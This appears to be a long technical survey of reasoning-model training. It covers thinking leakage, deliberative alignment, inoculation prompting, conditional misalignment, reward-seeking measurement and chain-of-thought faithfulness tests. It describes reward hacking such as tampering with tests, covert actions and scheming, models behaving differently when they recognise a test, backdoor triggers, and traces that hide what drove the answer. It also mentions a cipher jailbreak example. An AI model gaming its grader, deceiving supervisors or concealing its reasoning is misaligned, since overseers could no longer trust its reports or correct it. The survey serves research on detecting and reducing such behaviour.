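A model can still reason in its answer after an empty thinking block. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older chat model without a thinking mode. They counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" across all the responses to each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model and mode | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reflection words |
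|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5 | 59.9% | 703 | 0 |
| | Qwen3, no-think | 82.9% | 958 | 646 |
| | Qwen3, think | 92.8% | 4,384 | 83,703 |
| 2024 AIME | Qwen2.5 | 6.7% | 1,729 | 0 |
| | Qwen3, no-think | 24.0% | 4,062 | 184 |
| | Qwen3, think | 63.3% | 11,395 | 12,184 |
| GPQA | Qwen2.5 | 30.2% | 775 | 0 |
| | Qwen3, no-think | 47.9% | 1,365 | 616 |
| | Qwen3, think | 59.1% | 7,451 | 66,152 |

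No-think mode removed 98% to 99% of the reflection words, but its answers were still longer than those of the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A judge model found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the no-think answers, depending on the benchmark and the size of the Qwen3 model. This second result is weaker than it sounds, because any worked solution counts as reasoning and the sample prompt in the paper includes a request to reason step by step. The team does not report the judge's verdicts on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose answers would probably have counted as reasoning too.

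Lei and colleagues found that whether a model reasons in its answer depends more on the form of the question than on whether thinking is switched on. With thinking off or at its minimum, six models wrote at least one explicit step of inference in 5% of answers to yes/no questions, 46% of answers to multiple-choice questions and nearly all answers to open-ended mathematics problems. Instructing the models to answer without any reasoning lowered these shares to 0.1%, 5% and 62%. For the five models that can switch thinking off completely, the instruction also lowered accuracy on the open-ended problems by about 15 points. When the researchers started the answer themselves, so that the model's next token had to be inside the answer box, the accuracy of four models on these problems fell from 84% to 33%. Much of the reasoning in no-think mode may therefore be necessary to solve the problem.

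Wang and colleagues found better evidence that think-mode training affects no-think mode in models they trained themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on direct answers alone, and separately on a mixture of direct answers and R1 traces. On MATH500, the model trained on direct answers scored 53.1%, with 430 tokens per answer and no reflection words. The model trained on the mixture scored 77.4% in no-think mode, with 2,971 tokens per answer and 64,622 reflection words in total. On the 2024 AIME, however, it wrote only one reflection word in no-think mode.

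Four changes made no-think answers shorter: more training data, a larger share of direct answers, different questions for the two modes, and training on traces before mixing the modes, as Qwen3 did. With 20,000 examples, training on traces first reduced the average no-think answer on MATH500 to 870 tokens, from 2,214 with mixed training.

The team's final recipe used two phases and 140,000 examples. The team kept the same questions for both modes because separate questions would have meant a smaller dataset. The table compares the recipe's results in no-think mode with those of mixed training on 80,000 examples.

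| Benchmark | Recipe | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mixed | 63.2% | 1,086 | 5,917 |
| | Two-phase | 63.6% | 586 | 522 |
| MMLU-STEM | Mixed | 81.0% | 2,014 | 24,653 |
| | Two-phase | 60.6% | 957 | 4,017 |

The recipe clearly reduces leakage, but the claim that it maintains accuracy holds only for MATH500. On MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, accuracy fell by 20 points, which suggests the leaked reasoning had been producing many of the right answers. The counts of reflection words are also unstable. A second evaluation of the two-phase recipe on MATH500 found 1,535 instead of 522.

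### A causal audit of training in no-think mode

Some researchers train hybrid models only in no-think mode, hoping for better answers with little compute. In September 2026, Liu and Honavar asked how much of the improvement comes from what they call thinking leakage, where the model uses reasoning in no-think mode that it could already do in think mode. They trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B with GRPO, with SFT on reasoning traces, and with on-policy self-distillation. They tested the trained models on 120 competition problems, 30 each from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two rounds of HMMT, another competition, with 16 answers per problem.

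Counting words cannot show what causes a gain, so they intervened inside the network. At each layer, the network represents a token as a list of numbers called an activation, with 4,096 numbers in Qwen3-8B. Liu and Honavar averaged the activations at layer 20 over the original model's responses in each mode. The difference between the averages is a direction that leads from no-think to think:

v = h_think − h_no-think

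If h′ is the no-think average after training, the drift towards think mode is

d = (h′ − h_no-think) · v / |v|²

The original model's no-think average has d = 0 and its think average d = 1. After 500 steps of GRPO, Qwen3-8B's no-think average had moved two thirds of the original distance between the modes, almost exactly along v. Its think average had moved only a tenth of that distance.

Next, they added a multiple of v to every generated token's activation in the original model, without changing its weights. This technique is called steering. They also subtracted d · v from the activations in the trained models to remove the drift that training had produced. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B.

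| Model | Mode | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No-think | 17.8% | 4,268 |
| Original, plus v | No-think | 33.5% | 6,850 |
| Original, plus 2v | No-think | 45.1% | 14,587 |
| After GRPO | No-think | 47.2% | 9,293 |
| After GRPO, minus the drift | No-think | 34.9% | 6,991 |
| Original | Think | 55.7% | 17,782 |

At the best strength, steering the original model along a single direction, computed without any training, reproduced 92% to 110% of the gain of the best trained checkpoint, depending on the model. But that strength was 1.5 to 2 times the distance between the modes, much further than GRPO had moved Qwen3-8B. In the Qwen models, the steered responses were also more than 1.5 times as long as the trained model's.

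Subtracting the drift is a more direct test of what training did. Nine checkpoints had both improved and moved towards think mode, and they lost 54.5% of their accuracy gain on average. Liu and Honavar define the leakage ratio as the share lost:

λ = (accuracy after training − accuracy with the drift removed) / (accuracy after training − original accuracy)

For Qwen3-8B after GRPO, λ is (47.2 − 34.9) / (47.2 − 17.8) = 42%. Across the nine checkpoints, λ ranged from 42% to 79%. It was about 50% for GRPO and about 60% for SFT. The higher SFT value is unsurprising because the SFT runs trained the model to write long reasoning traces in no-think mode.

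The opposite calculation, which adds a checkpoint's drift to the original model, gives somewhat lower figures. The original model's accuracy rises by 28% to 73% of that checkpoint's gain. The two calculations usually differ by only a few accuracy points, but the difference matters when the total gain is small.

Several controls support a causal reading. Subtracting a random direction from the best checkpoints hardly changed their accuracy. Subtracting their drift along a second direction, from no-think answers to the clean solution that follows a trace, also had little effect, although the Qwen models had almost no such drift to remove. Two MiniCPM checkpoints had moved away from think mode during training and become less accurate. Reversing their drift raised each one's accuracy by 1.7 points, whereas an intervention that only damaged the model should have lowered it.

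The subtraction did some damage. The checkpoint with the 79% ratio got stuck in repetition in 28% of its responses afterward, compared with 5% before, so the 79% is probably too high. Across the checkpoints, 91% of the accuracy loss remained among responses that ended normally. Part of the effect could also come from length, because think-mode responses are much longer and none of the control directions made answers longer without adding deliberation. On the other hand, leakage may take forms that a single direction misses, so the remaining gain isn't necessarily new skill at direct answering.

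### Separate weights for each mode

Leakage might persist because both modes use the same weights. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each mode its own copy of every transformer layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. The modes still share the attention part, which moves information between tokens. The last /think or /no_think flag in the prompt selects one copy for the whole response, so generating a token takes no more computation than in the original model. The model has about 1.67 times as many parameters as the original, while two separate models would have twice as many.

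The split model was fine-tuned on 27,000 reasoning traces and 27,000 direct answers. When trained from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it scored 44.7% on the 2024 AIME in no-think mode, averaging 4,101 tokens and 0.35 reflection words per answer. An ordinary model trained with the two-phase recipe scored 35.3%, averaging 8,665 tokens and 6.01 reflection words. Think-mode accuracy was about the same, at 61.3% for the split model and 60.0% for the ordinary one. On MATH500, the split model's no-think answers were a third shorter than the ordinary model's but slightly less accurate.

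With Qwen2.5-7B, the reported gain on the AIME was larger, from 3.3% to 26.0%, but the comparison looks unfair. The team writes that both models were trained on the same data, but the ordinary model's MATH500 results (63.56% and 593.09 tokens) are identical to those in the group's 2025 study, which used a different dataset.

The modes are also not fully separated, because they still share attention weights. When the team started from the hybrid Qwen3-4B, no-think answers on the AIME averaged 5,597 tokens, compared with 1,329 when they started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They suspect that the shared weights retain the starting model's reasoning behavior.

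### When leakage is a fault

Leakage uses extra tokens, but that may be acceptable to someone who mainly wants correct answers. After GRPO, Qwen3-8B's no-think mode was far more accurate than before and used about half as many tokens as the original think mode. Liu and Honavar point out that their GRPO runs allowed at most 8,192 tokens per response, which may have taught the model to reason more concisely. That would be useful even if the reasoning itself was not new.

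Leakage of reasoning into the answer is a problem when the answer has to be short. A program that allows only 256 tokens may receive half a derivation and no result, which switching thinking off was supposed to prevent.

Leakage is also a problem when training gives a bonus for correct answers in no-think mode. Liu and Honavar report that Gan and colleagues treat it as reward hacking, because the model can get the bonus by leaving the thinking block empty and then thinking in its answer. Some developers limit the length of no-think responses during training to prevent this.

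Researchers cannot conclude from a higher no-think score that a method improved direct answering or raised the best accuracy the model can reach. To test the second claim, Liu and Honavar recommend comparing the trained model with the original model's think mode at several token budgets. In their experiments, no trained checkpoint matched the original's think mode. The best ones fell short by 8.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 9.9 for Qwen3-4B and 14.8 for MiniCPM4.1-8B.

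## Instructions present during training and absent in use

Developers sometimes deliberately include an instruction in the prompt during training and leave it out in use. If the model writes a response with the instruction in the prompt and then trains on that response without it, the model learns to behave that way even when the instruction is absent. Keeping the instruction in the prompt while the model trains can prevent this.

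| Method | Prompt when the response is written | Prompt when the model trains on it |
|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | Asks for good behaviour | Ordinary |
| Inoculation prompting with existing data | Varies, since the responses already exist | Asks for or permits bad behaviour |
| Inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning | Permits bad behaviour | Permits bad behaviour |
| Recontextualization | Discourages bad behaviour | Permits bad behaviour |

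In all four cases, users later meet the model with an ordinary prompt.

### Context distillation

Suppose an instruction s, such as a request to check every sum, makes a model answer better. The developer samples a response y to problem x with the instruction in the prompt, deletes the instruction, and fine-tunes the model to write y in response to x alone. The loss is

L(θ) = − E[ log π(y | x; θ) ], with y sampled from π(y | s, x; θ₀)

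where θ₀ stands for the weights before fine-tuning. This loss is smallest when π(y | x; θ) = π(y | s, x; θ₀), which means that the new model behaves without the instruction as the old one did with it.

Self-distillation, covered earlier, is a related on-policy method. What the student learns depends on the extra information its teacher sees. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *One Student, Many Teachers*, warn that a teacher that can see the correct answer tends to justify it instead of deriving it. With such a teacher, a Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters improved only from an average of 21.2% on four tasks to about 22.6%. Teachers with a learned soft prompt (a set of trained vectors placed before the problem) brought the average to 56.2%. Those vectors had been fitted to the reference answers, so information from the answers still reached the student, but as a general skill at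 the task.

### Deliberative alignment

The best-known use of context distillation in reasoning models is for safety rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. For each safety-related prompt, put the relevant part of OpenAI's written safety specification into the system prompt, and have the model write a trace and an answer.
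3. Filter the responses with a reward model that can read the specification, and delete the specification from the records.
4. Fine-tune the model on these records.
5. Apply reinforcement learning, with the same reward model scoring the responses.

Nobody had to write traces or answers by hand. The traces from step 2 cite the rules, but the prompt in step 4 no longer includes them, so the model can predict the citations only by storing the rules in its weights. Older methods used written rules to label or rank responses, and the model had to infer the rules from the labels.

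OpenAI's example is a request, written in a simple letter-substitution cipher, for a way to pay for a porn site without the police tracing the money. In its trace, o1 decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, identifies the user's attempt to trick it, and refuses.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted malicious prompts better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, and refused harmless ones less often. That comparison doesn't isolate the method's effect, because o1 also differed from those models in general reasoning ability. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) criticises the fine-tuning stage for giving the rules in a trace the same importance as the analysis that follows them.

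GPT-5's safety training kept the data steps and changed the reward. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that the older models learned to judge whether the user meant harm. As a result, o3 gave full instructions for igniting a firework compound remotely when the question was phrased technically, and refused when a blunter question asked for the same information. For GPT-5, the reward is

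r = h · s

where h is a score for helpfulness and s a score for safety, each between 0 and 1. A detailed but dangerous answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0 earns nothing, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives might earn 0.6. In a controlled comparison, the new training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear. It also raised the helpfulness of safe answers to malicious prompts by more than a point on a four-point scale.

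OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later used deliberative alignment to train models on a short specification against scheming, whose first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini across more than 180 test environments unlike those used in training.

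These reductions probably overstate the change in ordinary use. The trained models also recognised more often that they were in a test, and covert actions became more common when the researchers edited remarks about being tested out of the traces. On conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI notes that it measured the two sets differently and doesn't fully understand the gap.

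### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes a dataset teaches a useful skill and a bad habit together. To limit how much of the habit the model learns, the developer can add an instruction that asks for it to the training prompts, then remove the instruction in use. The instruction makes the habit more likely during training, so fine-tuning changes the weights less to produce it. The push on a token has size 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives it (see the section on supervised fine-tuning). Suppose every training response is in Spanish. Without an instruction, the model might give the first Spanish word a probability of 0.01, so the push is 0.99. After the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the probability might be 0.95, so the push is only 0.05.

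In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (October 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school math problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. They trained one model with an instruction to answer in Spanish and another with an instruction to write in capitals. They then gave both models unrelated prompts without any instruction. The first model almost never answered in Spanish but still often wrote in capitals, and the second did the reverse.

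In a second test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the team added the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French.

The more serious application is reducing emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly elsewhere. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may start giving harmful advice or expressing hostility to humans. Tan and colleagues added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets known to have this effect. Misalignment fell substantially on all three, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. One of the datasets contained only odd tastes in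 art and music, so the instruction helped even where the responses weren't harmful.

The team also tried a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. They combined 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a special string in the user's message, and 6,000 examples of secure code without the string. An instruction that described an evil assistant "only when an unusual token is in the user prompt" largely disabled the trigger, although it didn't name the string. An instruction that mentioned evil but no trigger had much less effect.

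The meaning of the instruction evidently matters. A placebo prompt that resembled a working one but didn't mention errors in the code gave no protection against emergent misalignment. In another test, the team taught a small Qwen model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations after this training but not before. This fits the surprise explanation, because "You are Bob" can make Spanish predictable only once the model associates Bob with Spanish.

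### Use against reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model can discover reward hacks, ways to satisfy the verifier without doing the task, such as tampering with the tests that check its code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that learning such hacks in production training environments made a model misbehave more broadly. Safety training on chat prompts removed the misbehaviour in chats, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

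This broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90% when the prompt permitted hacking throughout training, both while the model generated its rollouts and while it trained on them. The aim was to stop hacking from spreading into other misbehaviour. An instruction that permits hacking is unlikely to prevent the hacking itself. Anthropic has since used the technique in training Claude. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) mentions its use in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview.

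Recontextualization, introduced by Azarbal and colleagues, uses one prompt to generate responses and another to train on them. The model first writes responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, so fewer of them contain any. It then trains on those responses as though it had written them under a prompt that permits misbehaviour. This teaches the model to behave well even when the prompt allows otherwise.

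Changing the prompt between generation and training isn't enough on its own. MacDiarmid and colleagues also took finished episodes, rewrote their prompts to say that hacking was fine, and used the edited episodes for supervised fine-tuning. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the resulting model was still misaligned, especially in agentic tests. Unlike recontextualization, which starts from better responses, this variant attached a permissive prompt to responses written without one.

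### Conditional misalignment

A model that behaves well under ordinary prompts may have learned to misbehave only in the setting where its bad training examples occurred. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They tested models on eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that resembled the training data. For models trained on insecure code, the second prompt could be as harmless as a request to write the answer as a Python string.

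| Model and training | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, prompt resembling training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chats | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | About 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching purposes | Near zero | 7.1% |

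The result in the third row is much less worrying than the others because later training on harmless chats removed nearly all of the misalignment in both settings. In the fourth row, the users' messages explained why they wanted insecure code, and this explanation works much like an inoculation prompt. GPT-4o trained on the same data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time under the teaching prompt, so the effect also depends on the model.

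Inoculation prompts can become triggers for misaligned behavior. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" led it to give misaligned answers. These system prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

In one experiment, the training data combined 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the fine-tuned model called itself Hitler in 31% of responses when the question used the same unusual answer format as the 90. The team then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of them did so in at most 1% of responses. Restoring the training instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite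 instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back.

These rates varied widely between runs. Under the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never gave the name and others gave it 90% of the time. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only close paraphrases of it restored the behaviour. Nobody can yet predict from an inoculation prompt which other prompts will trigger the behaviour.

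In Anthropic's training, unlike in these experiments, the model writes its own responses and reasons before answering, and both differences might help. Dubiński and colleagues approximated each with supervised fine-tuning on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the exact training prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the open questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own responses, and 21.6% after training on Qwen3-32B's. Under similar or opposite prompts, GPT-4.1 trained on its own responses gave no misaligned answers. Training on a model's own responses also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but it didn't help Qwen3-32B.

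For DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the training prompt was 18.4% after training on answers that Qwen3-32B had written without reasoning, and 3.1% after training on full traces and answers. Most of this drop must have a cause other than the content of the traces, because misalignment was already down to 6.3% when Dubiński and colleagues deleted the traces and kept only the answers and empty thinking tags. They suggest that the traces act as a longer inoculation by explaining that the user wants a wrong answer, but this could account for only the rest of the drop.

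### Partial protection and fixed prompts

None of those experiments used reinforcement learning. Wong and colleagues did use it in a 2026 study, and Africa and Holmes report that inoculation prompting gave only partial protection against reward hacking there. Anthropic's figure of 75% to 90% measures how far misalignment spread beyond the hacking, so the two results don't conflict.

Africa and Holmes also cite Riché and Warncke, who attribute part of the technique's effect to the presence of a fixed training prompt. If the same sentence precedes every training example, the model can tie everything it learns to that sentence, and some of the learning disappears when the sentence is removed. The drop in benchmark scores when researchers removed a training template, described earlier, may have a similar cause. If Riché and Warncke are right, inoculation should weaken good habits too. Tan and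 colleagues' first experiment gives a hint of this, since the Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well, though the same didn't happen with Qwen.

A fixed prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the placebo prompt was also fixed and didn't work. Still, varying the wording is an easy precaution. O'Brien, Young and colleagues followed Riché and Warncke's advice in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), drawing each inoculation prompt at random from 64 paraphrases.

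### Tokens that users cannot type

Any user can type an inoculation prompt written in English, so two groups tried to replace it with a new token that only the developer can insert. Meaningless prompts don't inoculate, and a new token means nothing to the model, so the developer first has to give it a meaning.

During mid-training, O'Brien and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron base model on about 300 million tokens of invented documents describing AI systems that may misbehave in a "quarantine" context and behave well everywhere else. A new token marked that context. The team then fine-tuned the model on 18,447 examples of risky advice about money, medicine and extreme sports, with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. It gave risky advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model that had seen the same system prompts but not the documents.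 Average misalignment on other tests was 0.17, compared with 0.41.

Plain inoculation prompting did better than the quarantine method on risky advice and about as well on the other tests, and it needed no extra mid-training. The quarantine method was also unreliable at 30 and 550 billion parameters, and prompts similar to the quarantine prompt increased misalignment even without the token.

Africa and Holmes first trained only the token's vectors, with the model's weights frozen, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the bad trait. They then fine-tuned the model on bad examples with the token as the whole system prompt, mixed in clean examples, and deleted the token's vectors before deployment. In the informative comparisons on their main tasks, models trained with an English inoculation prompt gave 12% to 32% misaligned answers when that prompt was added back, while models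 trained with the token gave at most 8% when given the same prompt. For a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice, using the token instead of the English prompt in training reduced the rate from 32% to 0.1%.

Africa and Holmes describe the bad behaviour as hidden in the weights rather than deleted. In tests on medical advice, some typed prompts brought part of it back. An attacker who had the weights and used gradients to search for a system prompt recovered nearly all of it from a Gemma model and about half from an OLMo model, but failed with a Qwen model. The token barely helped on a task that tested whether models agree with users' wrong arithmetic. With it, the Qwen model agreed 27.4% of the time, compared with 29.8% without inoculation and 17.7% with an English prompt.

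### What models learn about the grader

The grader, the program or model that scores responses, is also part of the training setting, though the prompt usually doesn't mention it. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) use the prompt to describe the model's actual, flawed grader during training and a better grader in use. In one experiment, they rewarded a Qwen model for agreeing with users' wrong sums, and a label in each prompt stated how easily the grader was swayed. When the label later described a grader that could not be swayed, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. The method is promising but unreliable, since three of the nine runs showed no real improvement.

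This method depends on the model adjusting its behaviour to what the grader rewards. The same tendency is a danger when it appears unintended, because a model that follows the grader behaves as its developers want only while the grader does too. In training, the two kinds of model may look identical. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate them:

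1. Take two copies of the same model.
2. Fine-tune one on invented documents which report that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
3. Fine-tune the other on documents that report the reverse.
4. Give both copies a task that they can finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

The difference between the copies measures how much behaviour follows the grader. The team used documents because a preference stated in the prompt might look like a test.

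They applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. At an early checkpoint, the copy told that the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 40% of the time, and the other copy did so 24% of the time. At a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late checkpoint had broken its promise nearly 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so its default behaviour was already what a grader that rewards finishing would favour. In 14 coding tests, whose documents concerned harmless matters such as quotation mark style, the preference for the grader also rose during training, though not equally on every test. Preferences between parties other than the grader changed little.

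Training on reward hacks had a similar effect. Opposite beliefs about the grader shifted gpt-oss-120b's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points in a version trained on reward hacks.

The o3 result may not hold for reinforcement learning in general. In a December 2026 blog post, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji tried the same approach on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

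One possible reason is the variety of the training tasks. Suppose each reward multiplies the odds of the habit that earned it by 1.01, and training has 1,000 rewarded updates spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A habit useful for only one kind of task receives 10 updates, which raise its odds by about 10%. The habit of working out what the grader checks could help with every task, so it could receive all 1,000 updates, which would raise its odds about 21,000-fold. With only one kind of task, both habits would grow equally. The blog post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

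Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for comparing and testing arguments about how traits spread. The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team has tested it on real reinforcement learning runs. Neither the o3 nor the Olmo 3 experiment varied the training tasks, so such measurements could help show whether task variety explains the difference between them.

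## Whether the displayed reasoning shows how the answer was reached

A model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards may never write that thinking down. Its displayed reasoning is faithful only if it includes the factors that led the model to its answer. The reasoning can be valid without being faithful, because validity only requires that the steps correctly derive the answer.

Suppose a prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20 and also contains an answer key that gives 77. The model answers 77 because of the key, but its trace adds the eight primes correctly and doesn't mention the key. The trace is a valid proof, but it is unfaithful, because the model would have answered 77 even if the addition had given a different number.

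Now suppose there is no key. The model writes the running totals 5, 10, 17, 27, 40, 57 and 76, and answers 76. The derivation is invalid because the fourth total should be 28. The trace is still faithful, because the model computed each total from the one before it and the mistake at 27 carried through to the answer.

### Why training does not require faithfulness

In SFT, the loss measures how well the student predicts the tokens of a given trace. At best, that trace records how the teacher reached its answer, and the student may reach the answer in some other way. Some training traces don't record how the answer was reached at all, such as those that STaR's model wrote after seeing the correct answer.

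An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so the rollout that copied 77 from the key earns 1 and the one that reached 76 by addition earns 0. Training therefore reinforces the unfaithful trace and discourages the faithful one. Rewards for individual steps depend on whether the steps are correct, not on whether the model used them to reach its answer.

Outcome rewards can indirectly favour faithful reasoning. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing down intermediate results, only rollouts whose answers depend on those results will succeed. This effect disappears whenever a shortcut also leads to the right answer.

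### Planting a hint

Researchers have no independent record of a model's internal reasoning to compare with its trace. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) gives this as its reason for testing something narrower, namely whether a trace mentions a cue that the researchers know changed the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
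2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those traces acknowledge the hint.

If the hint moves 40 answers to the hinted option and 10 of their traces acknowledge it, the faithfulness rate is 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's 2025 hint study, which introduced the six kinds of hint that Young used. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain why they left out the hint.

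Anthropic's study also found that reinforcement learning on outcomes made traces more faithful at first. Young describes the gains as modest, and they levelled off well before the traces became reliably faithful. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that more of the same training would not be enough. In a further experiment, reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often to earn rewards, yet they mentioned this in fewer than 2% of their traces, which is unsurprising because mentioning the hint earned no reward.

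Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. Two automated judges decided whether each trace acknowledged the hint. One was Claude Sonnet 4, and the other used keyword rules, with a panel of three models for unclear cases. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Faithful, judged by keywords and panel | Faithful, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
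| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

The measured faithfulness rate depends as much on the judge as on the model. Qwen3.5-27B has the highest rate of the 12 models under the keyword method but only the seventh highest under Claude. The keyword method accepts any mention of the hint, whereas Claude had to decide whether the trace depended on it. For hints about a professor's opinion, the keyword method found 97.3% of traces faithful and Claude found 53.9%. A trace can mention the professor and give other reasons for the answer without saying that the professor's opinion was the deciding factor.

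The result for R1 is also nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a more lenient judge may explain the difference. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model, which makes rates from different studies hard to compare. Within Young's study, model size, measured by active parameters, accounted for only about 7% of the variation between models.

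The kind of hint mattered more. Claude judged that models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those that claimed the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers's study of R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This may be because a suspicious hint gives the model more to discuss than a helpful one that fits the answer.

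### What a hint test can miss

Some switches to the hinted option happen by chance, because any added text can change a close decision. Suppose a hint changes 60 answers, 40 to the hinted option and 10 to each of the other two. About 10 of the 40 switches probably had nothing to do with the hint's content. If 10 of the 40 traces acknowledge the hint, the acknowledgment rate is 10/40, or 25%, without correcting for chance and 10/30, or 33%, with the correction. Young's rates are not corrected this way, so they may be somewhat too low.

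The test also covers only the hint the researchers planted. A trace that acknowledges the professor could still misreport every other influence on the answer. And if a model ignores the hint, there is nothing to measure. According to the LessWrong post *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, Anthropic has said in its system cards that newer Claude models no longer use the hints, which contradicts the post's title.

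### Cutting or altering the trace

The other common test checks whether the answer depends on the trace. Researchers cut a trace short or put a mistake into it, have the model answer from the altered version, and see whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, the model may have reached the answer without the trace. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced tests of this kind for Claude models and found that the trace's influence varied greatly between tasks. The paper also acknowledges that, without a separate view of the model's internal reasoning, it is unclear how much weight each test deserves.

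*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) argues that many of these experiments have mainly detected where the answer is written. Worked solutions in GSM8K usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia put errors into the last third of such solutions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B fell by 76 points. Taken alone, that drop would suggest that the model relies on the final steps, but when Garcia deleted only the answer line and kept all the reasoning, the same kind of damage lowered accuracy by just 4 points, from 96% to 92%.

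Another experiment kept the reasoning correct but made the answer line wrong. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave that wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. The rate was lower for larger models, at 30% for Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and about 1% for Qwen2.5-32B.

This criticism applies best to smaller models reading solutions that somebody else wrote. It does not show that written steps are useless while a model is producing them. In fact, when Garcia examined models during generation, they had settled on their final answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. A model can compute its answer step by step and still, when handed a finished solution, copy the last line. Garcia recommends three controls for future studies:

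- Ask the question without any trace, to see whether the model needs one.
- Record where the trace states the answer.
- Damage every part of the trace in turn, and not only the end.

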